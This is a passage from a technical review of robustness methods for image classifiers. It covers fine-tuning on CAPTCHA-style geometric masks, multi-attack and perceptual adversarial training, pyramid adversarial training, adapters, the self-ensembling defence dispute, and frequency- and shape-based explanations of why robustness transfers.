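Having only ten labels to choose from helped both the models and the people. At 50% opacity, DINOv2-B labels 86.5% of the ImageNette images correctly. When it must choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the same mask makes it misclassify 60.2% of the images it classified correctly without the mask. The study did not test people on the 1,000-class task, but they would also find it harder to name a dog's breed than to tell a dog from a church.

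The study did not include circles, the mask that reduced many models' performance the most. The only evidence that images keep their meaning under circles at 50% opacity or more is still the earlier researchers' visual judgement and a similarity score that was already low.

### Training on the masks

To test whether a model can learn to ignore overlays, Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 for three epochs. Half of the training images had a polygon mask at 25% opacity. For the first copy, every mask was the 3-4-2 mask in one colour scheme. For the second, the masks had the same shapes in two colour schemes. For the third, they had both colour schemes and randomly chosen shapes, with 3 to 10 sides, 2 to 10 per row and 2 to 10 nested inside one another.

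The researchers call this adversarial fine-tuning, but in the usual sense it is data augmentation with a chosen distortion, because no algorithm searched for masks that would raise the loss. The fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs to between 75% and 77%, compared with 80.0% for the standard ResNet-50 in the same study.

The training carried over well to stronger masks and new shapes. The first copy had seen masks only at 25% opacity, yet its attack success rate rose only slightly when Zimmerli and colleagues doubled the opacity. In the test with people, the 6-7-2 mask at 50% opacity differed from the mask used in training in number of sides, number of shapes and opacity. The fine-tuned model still reached 87.2%, compared with 26.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

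The same pattern appears with all 1,000 classes. The table compares the success rates of several masks in the familiar colours, using only the figures that Zimmerli and colleagues give in the text.

| Change from the 3-4-2 training mask | Standard ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|
| Five sides (5-4-2) | 38.7% | All below 16% |
| Twenty sides, five per row, three nested (20-5-3) | 46.8% | All below 16% |
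| Three nested shapes (3-4-3) | 3.3 times the rate of the worst copy | Lower for all three |
| Mask turned by 45° | 25.8% | Little change from the unturned mask |

The rotation result is weak evidence because turning the mask left parts of the picture uncovered, and the rotated mask was the easiest of those tested even for the standard ResNet-50. The results for new shapes are stronger evidence, especially for the first two copies, which had trained on a single pattern.

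The copies had more trouble with new colours. The first did noticeably worse in both colour schemes it wasn't trained on. The second, trained on two schemes, coped with both but did worse in a third. The third copy did best on unfamiliar colours, and when the shapes and colours were both new, it beat the other copies by 18 percentage points. Varied training helps, though all three copies still did worse in the new colour scheme than in the ones they were trained on.

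The blending formula suggests one possible reason. Undoing a mask at a given pixel requires the mask's colour m and its opacity, but not its shape. A network that learned to correct for a few particular tints could do so under both triangles and hexagons, but would fail when the tint changed. Zimmerli and colleagues draw a similar but broader conclusion, that networks learn to ignore shape and colour separately. They did not examine the network's features, so both explanations are tentative.

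For a CAPTCHA, this would mean that changing the shapes offers little protection against someone who has trained a model on earlier masks. Changing the colours offers more, but that protection might not last, because adding a second colour scheme to the training was enough to make the model more resistant to it.

All of these results come from one convolutional architecture and one family of masks. Zimmerli and colleagues did not fine-tune a vision transformer or a ConvNeXt, and they did not report how the fine-tuned copies handled the circle mask, fog, rotation or norm-bounded attacks.

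Jabary has released a vision transformer, CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on ImageNet images with the hCaptcha-style masks. The model card describes the training data and links to source code hosted by ETH-DISCO, a computing group at ETH Zurich. Neither the card nor the thesis chapter on the masks reports the model's accuracy on clean or masked images. Others can test the model, but its release alone doesn't show that the training worked.

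### What is known about adversarially trained models and overlays

Neither study reports a result for a vision transformer or ConvNeXt trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 changes. The closest evidence is from two overlay attacks in ImageNet-UA, whose results suggest different answers.

Kaleidoscope's coloured polygons resemble the geometric masks most. With random settings, they harmed the ℓ∞-trained Swin-S far more than they harmed two smaller standard models. This is weak evidence that ℓ∞-trained transformers would also do badly on geometric masks, because there was no matched standard Swin for comparison.

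Under the Wood attack, which uses distorted rings, the ℓ∞-trained ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B beat the large standard models. But the rings were optimised against each model, which tends to favour adversarially trained models. The geometric masks are fixed in advance, so they are closer to the random-settings test, on which the Swin-S did very badly.

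## Which training methods aim at distortions not seen in training, and what do they gain?

Unlike fine-tuning on masks and generalised adversarial training, which prepare a network for the kinds of distortion it trained on, several methods aim at kinds it has not seen. On small convolutional networks, the best of these raise accuracy under optimised warping by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, usually with some loss of clean accuracy. On vision transformers, they raise accuracy on drawings and randomly corrupted photographs, and slightly raise clean accuracy, but those tests involve no attacker.

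### Training on several attacks at once

One way to prepare for an unknown attack is to train on several known ones. For each training image x with label y, the program runs K attacks, which produce K altered images, A₁(x) to A_K(x). Tramèr and Boneh, who proved that robustness to ℓ∞ changes and to shifts can conflict, tried two ways of combining the losses:

- the average, L_avg = E[(1/K) Σₖ ℓ(Aₖ(x), y)]
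- the maximum, L_max = E[maxₖ ℓ(Aₖ(x), y)]

Here ℓ is the model's loss on one image and E is the average over the training images. If three attacks on an image give losses of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0, the averaging method trains on all three altered images, while the maximum method trains only on the one with a loss of 3.0. Maini, Wong and Kolter later merged the attacks into one, called multi-steepest descent (MSD). At every step, MSD computes an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 move and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

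Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, tested averaging and MSD with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their averaging set consisted of clean images, two ℓ∞ attacks and an ℓ2 attack by Carlini and Wagner. The network trained by averaging kept 34.4% accuracy under ordinary ℓ∞ PGD, compared with 47.3% for a network trained on that attack alone. MSD lost only 1.5 points. But when an attacker could choose the most harmful of all the attacks for each image, both methods did slightly worse than plain ℓ∞ training.

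### Risk extrapolation

Ibrahim and colleagues' remedy is risk extrapolation (REx), a method from research on changing data, which penalises unequal losses:

L_REx = L_avg + β Varₖ(E[ℓ(Aₖ(x), y)])

Varₖ is the variance of the average loss across the attacks, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a network's average losses under three attacks are 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0. Their mean is 1.5 and their variance about 1.17, so with β = 1 the total is 2.67. A network with a loss of 1.5 under every attack has the same mean but no variance, so its total is 1.5. The penalty therefore favours giving up some accuracy under weak attacks to gain accuracy under strong ones. Ibrahim and colleagues apply the penalty only once the network's accuracy on the training attacks has levelled off or peaked.

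All figures below are accuracies in per cent. In rows that combine several attacks, an image counts as correct only if the network resists all of them.

| Test | ℓ∞ only | Average | Average + REx | MSD | MSD + REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 77.4 |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 47.3 | 34.4 | 48.1 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | 17.4 | 14.5 | 29.6 | 17.9 | 20.9 |
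| All norm-bounded attacks together | 16.9 | 14.2 | 23.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Only those that no network trained on | 28.9 | 16.9 | 27.9 | 27.4 | 30.3 |
| ReColor (small colour changes) | 50.5 | 24.5 | 63.5 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| StAdv (warping) | 12.1 | 4.0 | 31.8 | 17.6 | 22.7 |
| Random corruptions | 52.3 | 26.5 | 48.2 | 42.1 | 51.2 |

The main gain, from 16.9% to 23.5% under all norm-bounded attacks, is weak evidence of robustness to unseen attacks because it comes largely from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which the averaging network was trained on. Against the norm-bounded attacks that no network was trained on, averaging with REx does slightly worse than plain ℓ∞ training.

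The warping result is stronger evidence. None of the networks trained on warping, and REx raised accuracy under StAdv to 31.8%, compared with 12.1% for ℓ∞ training, but lowered clean accuracy by four points. REx also raised accuracy on random corruptions by about 22 points for averaging and nine for MSD, though plain ℓ∞ training still scores slightly higher than both. The standard network in this comparison scores only 21.8% on those corruptions, which is unusually low, so the last row is best not compared with other studies.

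### Training within a perceptual distance

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi replaced the pixel norm with LPIPS, the learned similarity score. Perceptual adversarial training keeps the usual structure but changes the set of allowed images:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{d(xᵢ, x′) ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(x′), yᵢ)

where d is the LPIPS distance. One LPIPS radius can cover some warps, colour shifts and small pixel changes together, without a separate attack for each.

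*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) compares ResNet-50s trained in this way on CIFAR-10. The network trained at an LPIPS radius of 0.5 has 86.6% clean accuracy but only 5.8% accuracy under StAdv. Raising the radius to 1 increases accuracy under StAdv to 64.5%, but lowers clean accuracy to 71.6% and accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 from 38.8% to 28.7%.

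Dai and colleagues object to calling the warps and colour changes in such tests unforeseen, because the set of changes allowed in LPIPS training already contains a large portion of them. Networks can also remain vulnerable to changes within that set. The network trained at a radius of 1 has only 9.8% accuracy under the strongest LPIPS attack at a radius of 0.5, so the training attack probably missed many harmful changes.

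### Penalising the variation of features

Dai and colleagues' own method starts from a bound on how much worse a network can do when the attacker has more options than the training allowed. They call the training threat model S and the attacker's larger threat model T, and assume that T contains S. They split the network f into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a vector, and a classifier g, which turns that vector into class scores. The variation of h over T is the greatest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images:

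V(h, T) = E[max_{x₁, x₂ ∈ T(x)} ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂]

If L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses under the two threat models, then

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ σ V(h, T)

where σ limits how fast g's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. In words, the extra loss that the larger threat model causes is at most the variation of the features over it, multiplied by these two constants.

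For any image, the worst version in S is also in T, so its features are at most the maximum distance from those of the worst version in T. The class scores of the two versions therefore differ by at most σ times that distance, and their losses by at most ρσ times it. In most of the experiments, h is the whole network and g does nothing, so σ is 1. For the usual cross-entropy loss, ρ is at most √2, so an average variation of 0.5 over T would add at most about 0.7 to the loss.

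Nobody can compute V(h, T) during training without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an expansion function s, which increases from s(0) = 0 and satisfies V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every h that the architecture can represent. The bound becomes

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ σ s(V(h, S))

and reducing the variation over the training threat model now lowers the limit on the extra loss.

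The bound's usefulness for large distortions depends on that assumption. Dai and colleagues prove that s exists for a class of linear feature extractors and norm-bounded attacks. They also show that the assumption fails if S contains only the original image, because the variation over S is then zero for every network, however far its features move within T. A deep network might likewise give almost the same features for all changes of four brightness levels and very different ones for a half-opaque mask. An expansion function that allowed for such networks would be very large or would not exist.

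The training method adds the variation over S to the ordinary adversarial loss, with a weight λ:

min_f (1/n) Σᵢ [max_{x′ ∈ S(xᵢ)} ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) + λ max_{x′, x″ ∈ S(xᵢ)} ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂]

To compute the second term, PGD alters two copies of the image at once to push their features apart. The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, first without the penalty and then with it. The last two columns count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack named. "All attacks" means the training attack, ℓ∞ changes of 12/255, ℓ2 changes of 1, StAdv and ReColor.

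| Data and network | λ | Clean | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | ℓ∞ and StAdv | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 82.8 → 72.9 | 47.5 → 48.8 | 4.4 → 18.6 | 2.5 → 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.7 | 85.9 → 72.7 | 49.9 → 49.9 | 2.3 → 25.3 | 1.1 → 14.7 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.1 | 79.7 → 77.8 | 44.4 → 45.4 | 7.3 → 10.6 | 4.4 → 6.8 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | 0.1 | 80.6 → 78.0 | 49.6 → 50.8 | 34.3 → 42.4 | 25.7 → 31.8 |

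The penalty improves resistance to warping without lowering ℓ∞ robustness, but the larger gains come with clean accuracy losses of 10 to 13 points. These results give no evidence about large colour changes, because ReColor's changes were too mild to lower the accuracy of any of these networks further when added to the ℓ∞ attack.

The penalty works better with LPIPS training. At an LPIPS radius of 0.5, a λ of 0.1 raises accuracy under StAdv from 5.8% to 44.9% and lowers clean accuracy only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Accuracy under ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and ReColor together rises from 2.1% to 24.9%. An unpenalised network trained with twice the radius does slightly better, at 27.8%, but its clean accuracy is 13.5 points lower than the penalised network's. The penalty also lowers accuracy under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks by about seven points each.

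### Pyramid adversarial training

For vision transformers, researchers have mostly used adversarial images as extra training data, alongside clean ones, to improve accuracy on natural shifts. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, designed an attack for this purpose that can change an image a great deal without destroying the object. It adds perturbations at several scales:

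x_adv = clip(x + Σₛ mₛ · clip_ε(δₛ))

At scale s, all the pixels in each s×s block share the same change, separately for each colour channel. The inner clip limits each δₛ to 6/255, and the multiplier mₛ then enlarges it. The outer clip keeps pixel values in the valid range. Herrmann and colleagues use three scales:

| Block size | Blocks in a 224×224 image | Multiplier | Largest change, out of 255 |
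|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 49 | 20 | 120 |
| 16×16 | 196 | 10 | 60 |
| 1×1 | 50,176 | 1 | 6 |

The three limits add up to 186 brightness levels, compared with four in ordinary ℓ∞ training, so the attack can brighten, darken or tint whole regions of a picture but add only faint detail within them. The change resembles a crude patchwork of coloured overlays.

The loss is the sum of a clean term and an adversarial term. Standard ViT training uses Dropout, which switches off random units at each step. Researchers usually disable Dropout for the adversarial images, but Herrmann and colleagues switch off the same units for the clean and adversarial versions of an image, which they call matched Dropout. Their attack moves the image towards a random wrong label. With the usual attack, which raises the loss on the correct label, the ViT learned to recognise the attack itself and did better on attacked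 images than on clean ones.

The table compares ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except for ImageNet-C, where they are errors relative to AlexNet, so lower is better. The pixel attack is an ordinary ℓ∞ attack at 4/255, and the images it produces are also mixed with clean ones.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R | Sketch | Stylized | ImageNet-A |
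|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9 | 52.5 | 38.2 | 29.1 | 11.0 | 17.5 |
| Random pyramid changes | 80.1 | 52.5 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 11.6 | 19.2 |
| Pixel attack | 80.4 | 47.7 | 45.4 | 34.4 | 18.3 | 19.2 |
| Pyramid attack | 81.7 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 36.8 | 19.1 | 23.0 |
| Pyramid attack, no Dropout on attacked images | 79.4 | 54.7 | 52.3 | 40.3 | 22.3 | 14.1 |

On ImageNet-R, searching for harmful changes matters far more than their shape. Random pyramid changes add less than two points, while the pyramid attack adds more than nine. The pixel attack adds seven without using coarse scales. Coarse scales matter more on ImageNet-A, where they account for about four of the 5.5 points gained.

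This mixed training raises accuracy on ImageNet-A, whereas the purely adversarial training in ARES sharply lowered it. Matched Dropout is part of the reason. Without it, the model does even better on drawings and restyled pictures but does worse than the standard model on clean images, corrupted images and ImageNet-A.

The pyramid attack still helps with more data. After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, it adds five points on ImageNet-R, seven on Sketch and almost one on clean images. Its benefit is less consistent across architectures. In Discrete ViT, a transformer that also encodes patches with a learned visual vocabulary, the pixel attack does slightly better than the pyramid attack on ImageNet-R and Sketch. Herrmann and colleagues say they are not concerned with adversarial robustness, so these gains don't establish that the models would resist optimised fog or warping.

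### Adversarial adapters

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, wanted to keep both clean accuracy and resistance to attack. They trained a ViT-B/16 on clean and ℓ∞-attacked images together, but gave each kind of image its own small set of weights, called an adapter:

α L(f(x; ψ, φ_clean), y) + (1 − α) max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255} L(f(x + δ; ψ, φ_adv), y)

Here ψ is the set of shared weights, φ_clean and φ_adv are the two adapters, and α is the weight on clean images. The adapter can be as small as the classification token, a learned vector of 768 numbers that the transformer processes along with the image patches. The rest of the model has 86 million parameters. Swapping the token switches the model between a clean mode and a robust mode.

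Joint training without separate adapters produced no ℓ∞ robustness. With two tokens and α = 0.4, the clean mode reached 83.8% accuracy on clean images, and the robust mode reached 52.2% under a 40-step ℓ∞ attack, compared with 56.2% for a model trained only on attacked images. Neither mode combined high clean accuracy with robustness, however. In a run with α = 0.5, the clean mode had 0.01% accuracy under attack.

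A user may not know which mode suits an image, so Rebuffi and colleagues mix the two tokens into β φ_clean + (1 − β) φ_adv, which they call an adversarial model soup. Every model in their comparison uses the ViT-B/16 architecture. The ImageNet-C column here gives accuracy, and the conflict images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Sketch | Conflict images | ImageNet-A |
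|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.6 | 64.5 | 47.9 | 34.4 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial only | 76.9 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 40.1 | 59.5 | 12.4 |
| Pyramid attack | 83.1 | 67.0 | 51.8 | 38.6 | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Two tokens mixed, β = 0.9 | 83.7 | 70.1 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 40.0 | 38.2 |

The first two rows are better evidence about ℓ∞ training than the ViT-B pair in ARES, because the standard model in these rows is much stronger. Here ℓ∞ training raises accuracy on ImageNet-R by eight points, compared with 18 in ARES, and lowers accuracy on corruptions by nine points.

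The mixed token keeps most of the gain on ImageNet-R and avoids the losses on corruptions and ImageNet-A. Rebuffi and colleagues chose β = 0.9 because it gave the best average over these same test sets, so the figures are slightly inflated. The mixed token beats the pyramid model by an average of 2.4 points across eight test sets, which is probably too much to come from that choice alone.

They also tried the pyramid attack with separate tokens, and it averaged 60.5%, compared with 60.6% for the plain ℓ∞ attack. So once each kind of image has its own token, the large, coarse changes bring no extra benefit on average. Separating clean and attacked images seems to matter more than the choice of attack. The mix is also close to the clean mode, which has almost no ℓ∞ robustness, so its success on drawings doesn't show that it would withstand an attacker.

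### Self-ensembling without adversarial training

All of these methods need an attack during training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a three-part method that does not. They reasoned that people see an object from many distances and angles and with varying blur, while a classifier receives one sharp, still image.

1. The program makes four copies of the image at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4, adds random noise, shifts and small contrast and colour changes, and feeds all four to the network together.
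2. A separate linear classifier predicts the label from each of many intermediate layers. An attack on the final layer often leaves the earlier layers' predictions largely intact.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that no single layer can dominate.

CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest resulting score across layers. The combined score for a class is the median across layers or, in the self-ensemble, the third highest.

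Suppose three layers give the classes "dog" and "car" scores of (4, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 20), because an attack has fooled the last layer. The car has the higher plain average, 7.3 to 2.3. The first subtraction changes the scores to (0, −3), (0, −2) and (−20, 0), and the second leaves them unchanged. The medians are then 0 for the dog and −2 for the car, so the dog wins.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three self-ensembled ResNet-152s, without adversarial training, and reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The best adversarially trained models they cite had 73.7% and 42.7%. They tested a ViT-B/16 only in a side experiment, where it kept some accuracy at a radius of 5/255 with self-ensembling.

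Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) dispute those claims in *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*. The first version of their paper reported that a stronger attack cut robust accuracy to nearly zero, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that this attack had exceeded its limit of 8/255. Each of up to 20 rounds allowed a change of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. With the limit enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, using a stronger version of the model.

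Fort also argued that some successful attacks had changed what people saw. At a lecture, he showed an attacked image of a house that the model classified as a road and one of the sea that it classified as a mountain. Choosing from a short list, the audience mostly picked the model's labels. Two images shown to a lecture audience are too few to tell how often this happens.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and published a corrected version in February 2025. They trained the defence with its official code and tested it on 100 images per dataset. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

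| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, optimised without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| With gradients averaged over the defence's randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| With more steps and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Accuracy under attack falls sharply when the attack replaces CrossMax with a plain average, which shows that CrossMax had been masking useful gradients. Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the defence in which every image had an adversarial example nearby, and the original evaluation found only 60% of them. Their corrected result is the best current estimate of the released defence's robustness. The defence retains some robustness, as Fort had said, but far less than adversarial training achieves. Fort's larger models might do better, but Zhang and colleagues could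 not test them because their weights and training code were not public.

Jabary reached a similar conclusion in separate experiments with visible geometric masks and small ℓ∞ attacks. He tried all eight combinations of the defence's random noise, random shuffling of the resolutions and light adversarial training. Using all three worked best, and shuffling alone made the network less robust. The combined prediction did better than the last layer in all the difficult tests, but Jabary concluded that "zero-cost robustness" was out of reach without adversarial training. He tested only CIFAR-10 and warned that the results might not be representative.

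### Gains and costs compared

The gains below are in percentage points over the stated baseline. The warping tests are worst-case and use CIFAR-10, while the drawing tests are average-case and use ImageNet, so a method with a larger gain is not necessarily better.

| Method and network | Baseline | Seen in training | Tested on | Gain | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of attacks, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ training | Clean images, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks | StAdv | −8.1 | −0.8 |
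| Average with REx, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ training | Clean images, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks | StAdv | +19.7 | −4.0 |
| MSD, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ training | ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes | StAdv | +5.5 | −2.2 |
| LPIPS training at radius 1, ResNet-50 | LPIPS training at radius 0.5 | Changes within the LPIPS radius | StAdv | +58.7 | −15.0 |
| Variation penalty, WideResNet-28-10 | ℓ∞ training | ℓ∞ changes | ℓ∞ and StAdv | +23.0 | −13.2 |
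| Variation penalty with LPIPS training at radius 0.5, ResNet-50 | The same without the penalty | Changes within the LPIPS radius | StAdv | +39.1 | −1.5 |
| Pyramid attack, ViT-B/16 | Standard training | Clean images, changes at three scales | ImageNet-R; Sketch | +9.4; +7.7 | +1.8 |
| Mixed adversarial tokens, ViT-B/16 | Standard training | Clean images, ℓ∞ changes | ImageNet-R; Sketch | +6.8; +6.7 | +1.1 |
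| Self-ensembling, ResNet-152 | No matched baseline | Random noise, shifts, contrast and colour changes | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | About 11% accuracy remains | Unknown |

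## Why does robustness carry over to some distortions and not to others?

The best-tested explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. That should help when a distortion damages fine detail, as noise does, and hurt when it alters broad patterns, as fog does. Experiments on small convolutional networks mostly support this, though some results don't fit. Very few experiments have used adversarially trained vision transformers or ConvNeXts.

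### Frequency

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves carry grain and fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) subtracted original images from their corrupted versions to measure which frequencies each corruption changes. For noise and many kinds of blur, a relatively large share of the change is in high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low ones.

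Their Fourier test adds one wave at a time:

X′ = X + r·v·U

Here X is the image, U is a single wave pattern with an ℓ2 norm of 1, v is the strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. The program measures the model's error rate with each wave in turn and plots the rates by frequency. On CIFAR-10, with v = 4, the standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much more resistant to high frequencies than the standard network, but somewhat less resistant to the very lowest ones.

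Two models can differ in many ways besides the frequencies they use, so Yin and colleagues also trained networks with a filter in front that removes high or low frequencies from every image. The table gives the networks' accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Images | Standard | Adversarially trained | High frequencies removed | Low frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 |
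| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 | 53.7 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 89.3 | 64.5 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 78.1 |

There is good evidence that frequency affects how well a model resists a corruption. Removing high frequencies has the predicted effect on all four corruptions, without adversarial training. On ImageNet, removing low frequencies raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under fog from 57.2% to 64.6%.

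The adversarially trained network loses 17 points on fog, compared with nine on clean images, which fits the prediction. It loses only five on contrast, which fits less well. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% at the most severe contrast setting, so the harm may depend on severity or on the model.

An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows that frequency alone does not explain robustness to fog. They trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy under the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Real fog is a smooth, connected haze, and random noise with the same frequencies looks different. Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because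 natural images hold most of their content in the low ones.

This explanation is also harder to apply to newer architectures. In ARES, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B lost more accuracy on ImageNet-C than fog and contrast alone could explain. Even if the whole loss were spread across fog, contrast, brightness, snow and frost, its scores on those five would have to fall by an average of 43 points, so the model probably lost accuracy on some corruptions of fine detail too.

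Standard transformers may already have part of the benefit. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) used attacks limited to certain frequencies and found that ViTs resist high-frequency changes better than convolutional networks do, although adding convolutional modules weakens this resistance. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) applied the Fourier test to a large ViT and found low sensitivity at most frequencies. But BiT, a convolutional network also pre-trained on a large dataset, did about as well, so attention may not be the cause. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture, so the CIFAR-10 results may not hold for a ViT on ImageNet.

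The prediction for geometric masks is unclear. Most of the energy in a mask with four shapes per row is probably at fairly low frequencies, because the grid repeats four times across the picture, while the finest pattern that fits in 224 pixels repeats 112 times. However, in the filtered-noise tests on CIFAR-10, the standard network was clearly better only in the lowest band, at about one repeat per image.

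### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain vulnerability by what a network learns to use. A feature f is any number computed from an image x, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, it is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

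It is robust if some agreement remains after the most harmful allowed change δ:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a feature's average agreement with the correct class is 0.4 on clean images. If an attacker can reduce this only to 0.1, the feature is robust. If the attacker can reduce it to −0.2, the feature then points to the wrong class, so it is useful but non-robust. Standard training uses both kinds of feature because both raise accuracy. Adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features.

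To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made small adversarial changes to each training image so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image as that class. Nearly every new label looked wrong to a person. When the new classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on these images still reached 63.3% accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images. When all images of a class were given the same wrong label, a network that relied on their visible content would have misclassified the test images, yet the trained network reached 43.7%, far above the 10% expected from guessing. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

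In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. They started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the network's last-layer features matched those of the original. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a fairly robust network, but training on images rebuilt with a standard network produced almost no robustness.

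As Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, these experiments don't show that every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights without adding or removing useful features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people also use to recognize objects, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful, and proposes testing whether a network can learn good representations from them alone.

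The theory's main limitation for large distortions is that it defines a feature as robust only to a stated set of changes. A feature that survives changes of four brightness levels may fail under a rotation or a half-opaque mask, and the theory doesn't predict which features will fail. It can explain why adversarial training helps against other distortions that damage the same fragile features, but only after someone has identified those features.

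### Shape and texture

A more specific proposal is that the features left after adversarial training are mostly shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced the conflict images researchers use to test this. A standard ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. After training on restyled pictures, the same architecture relied more on shape and was more robust to many distortions.

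Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared standard convolutional networks with versions adversarially trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3. They used only photographs that both versions classified correctly, which reduces the effect of differences in clean accuracy. Each cell gives the standard network's result, then the adversarially trained one's, in per cent. The first row is the share of decisions that followed shape when shape and texture conflicted, and the other rows are accuracies.

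| Test | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions by shape | 26.4 → 65.3 | 25.1 → 65.6 | 22.2 → 70.4 |
| Patches in scrambled order | 34.6 → 16.9 | 49.7 → 31.2 | 58.0 → 34.5 |
| Restyled texture | 6.3 → 9.1 | 13.7 → 12.5 | 10.7 → 15.6 |
| Black and white only | 20.1 → 35.3 | 43.5 → 44.6 | 17.0 → 53.9 |
| Silhouettes | 7.7 → 9.3 | 10.2 → 24.1 | 4.0 → 22.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 35.1 → 44.9 | 58.3 → 38.8 | 56.9 → 48.8 |

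Adversarial training made all three networks rely more on shape. It usually helped when texture was missing and always hurt when scrambling destroyed the shape, which fits the gains on drawings in ARES. Chen and colleagues write that the adversarially trained networks did no better on ImageNet-C, but this conflicts with their AlexNet figures, one of which may be a mistake.

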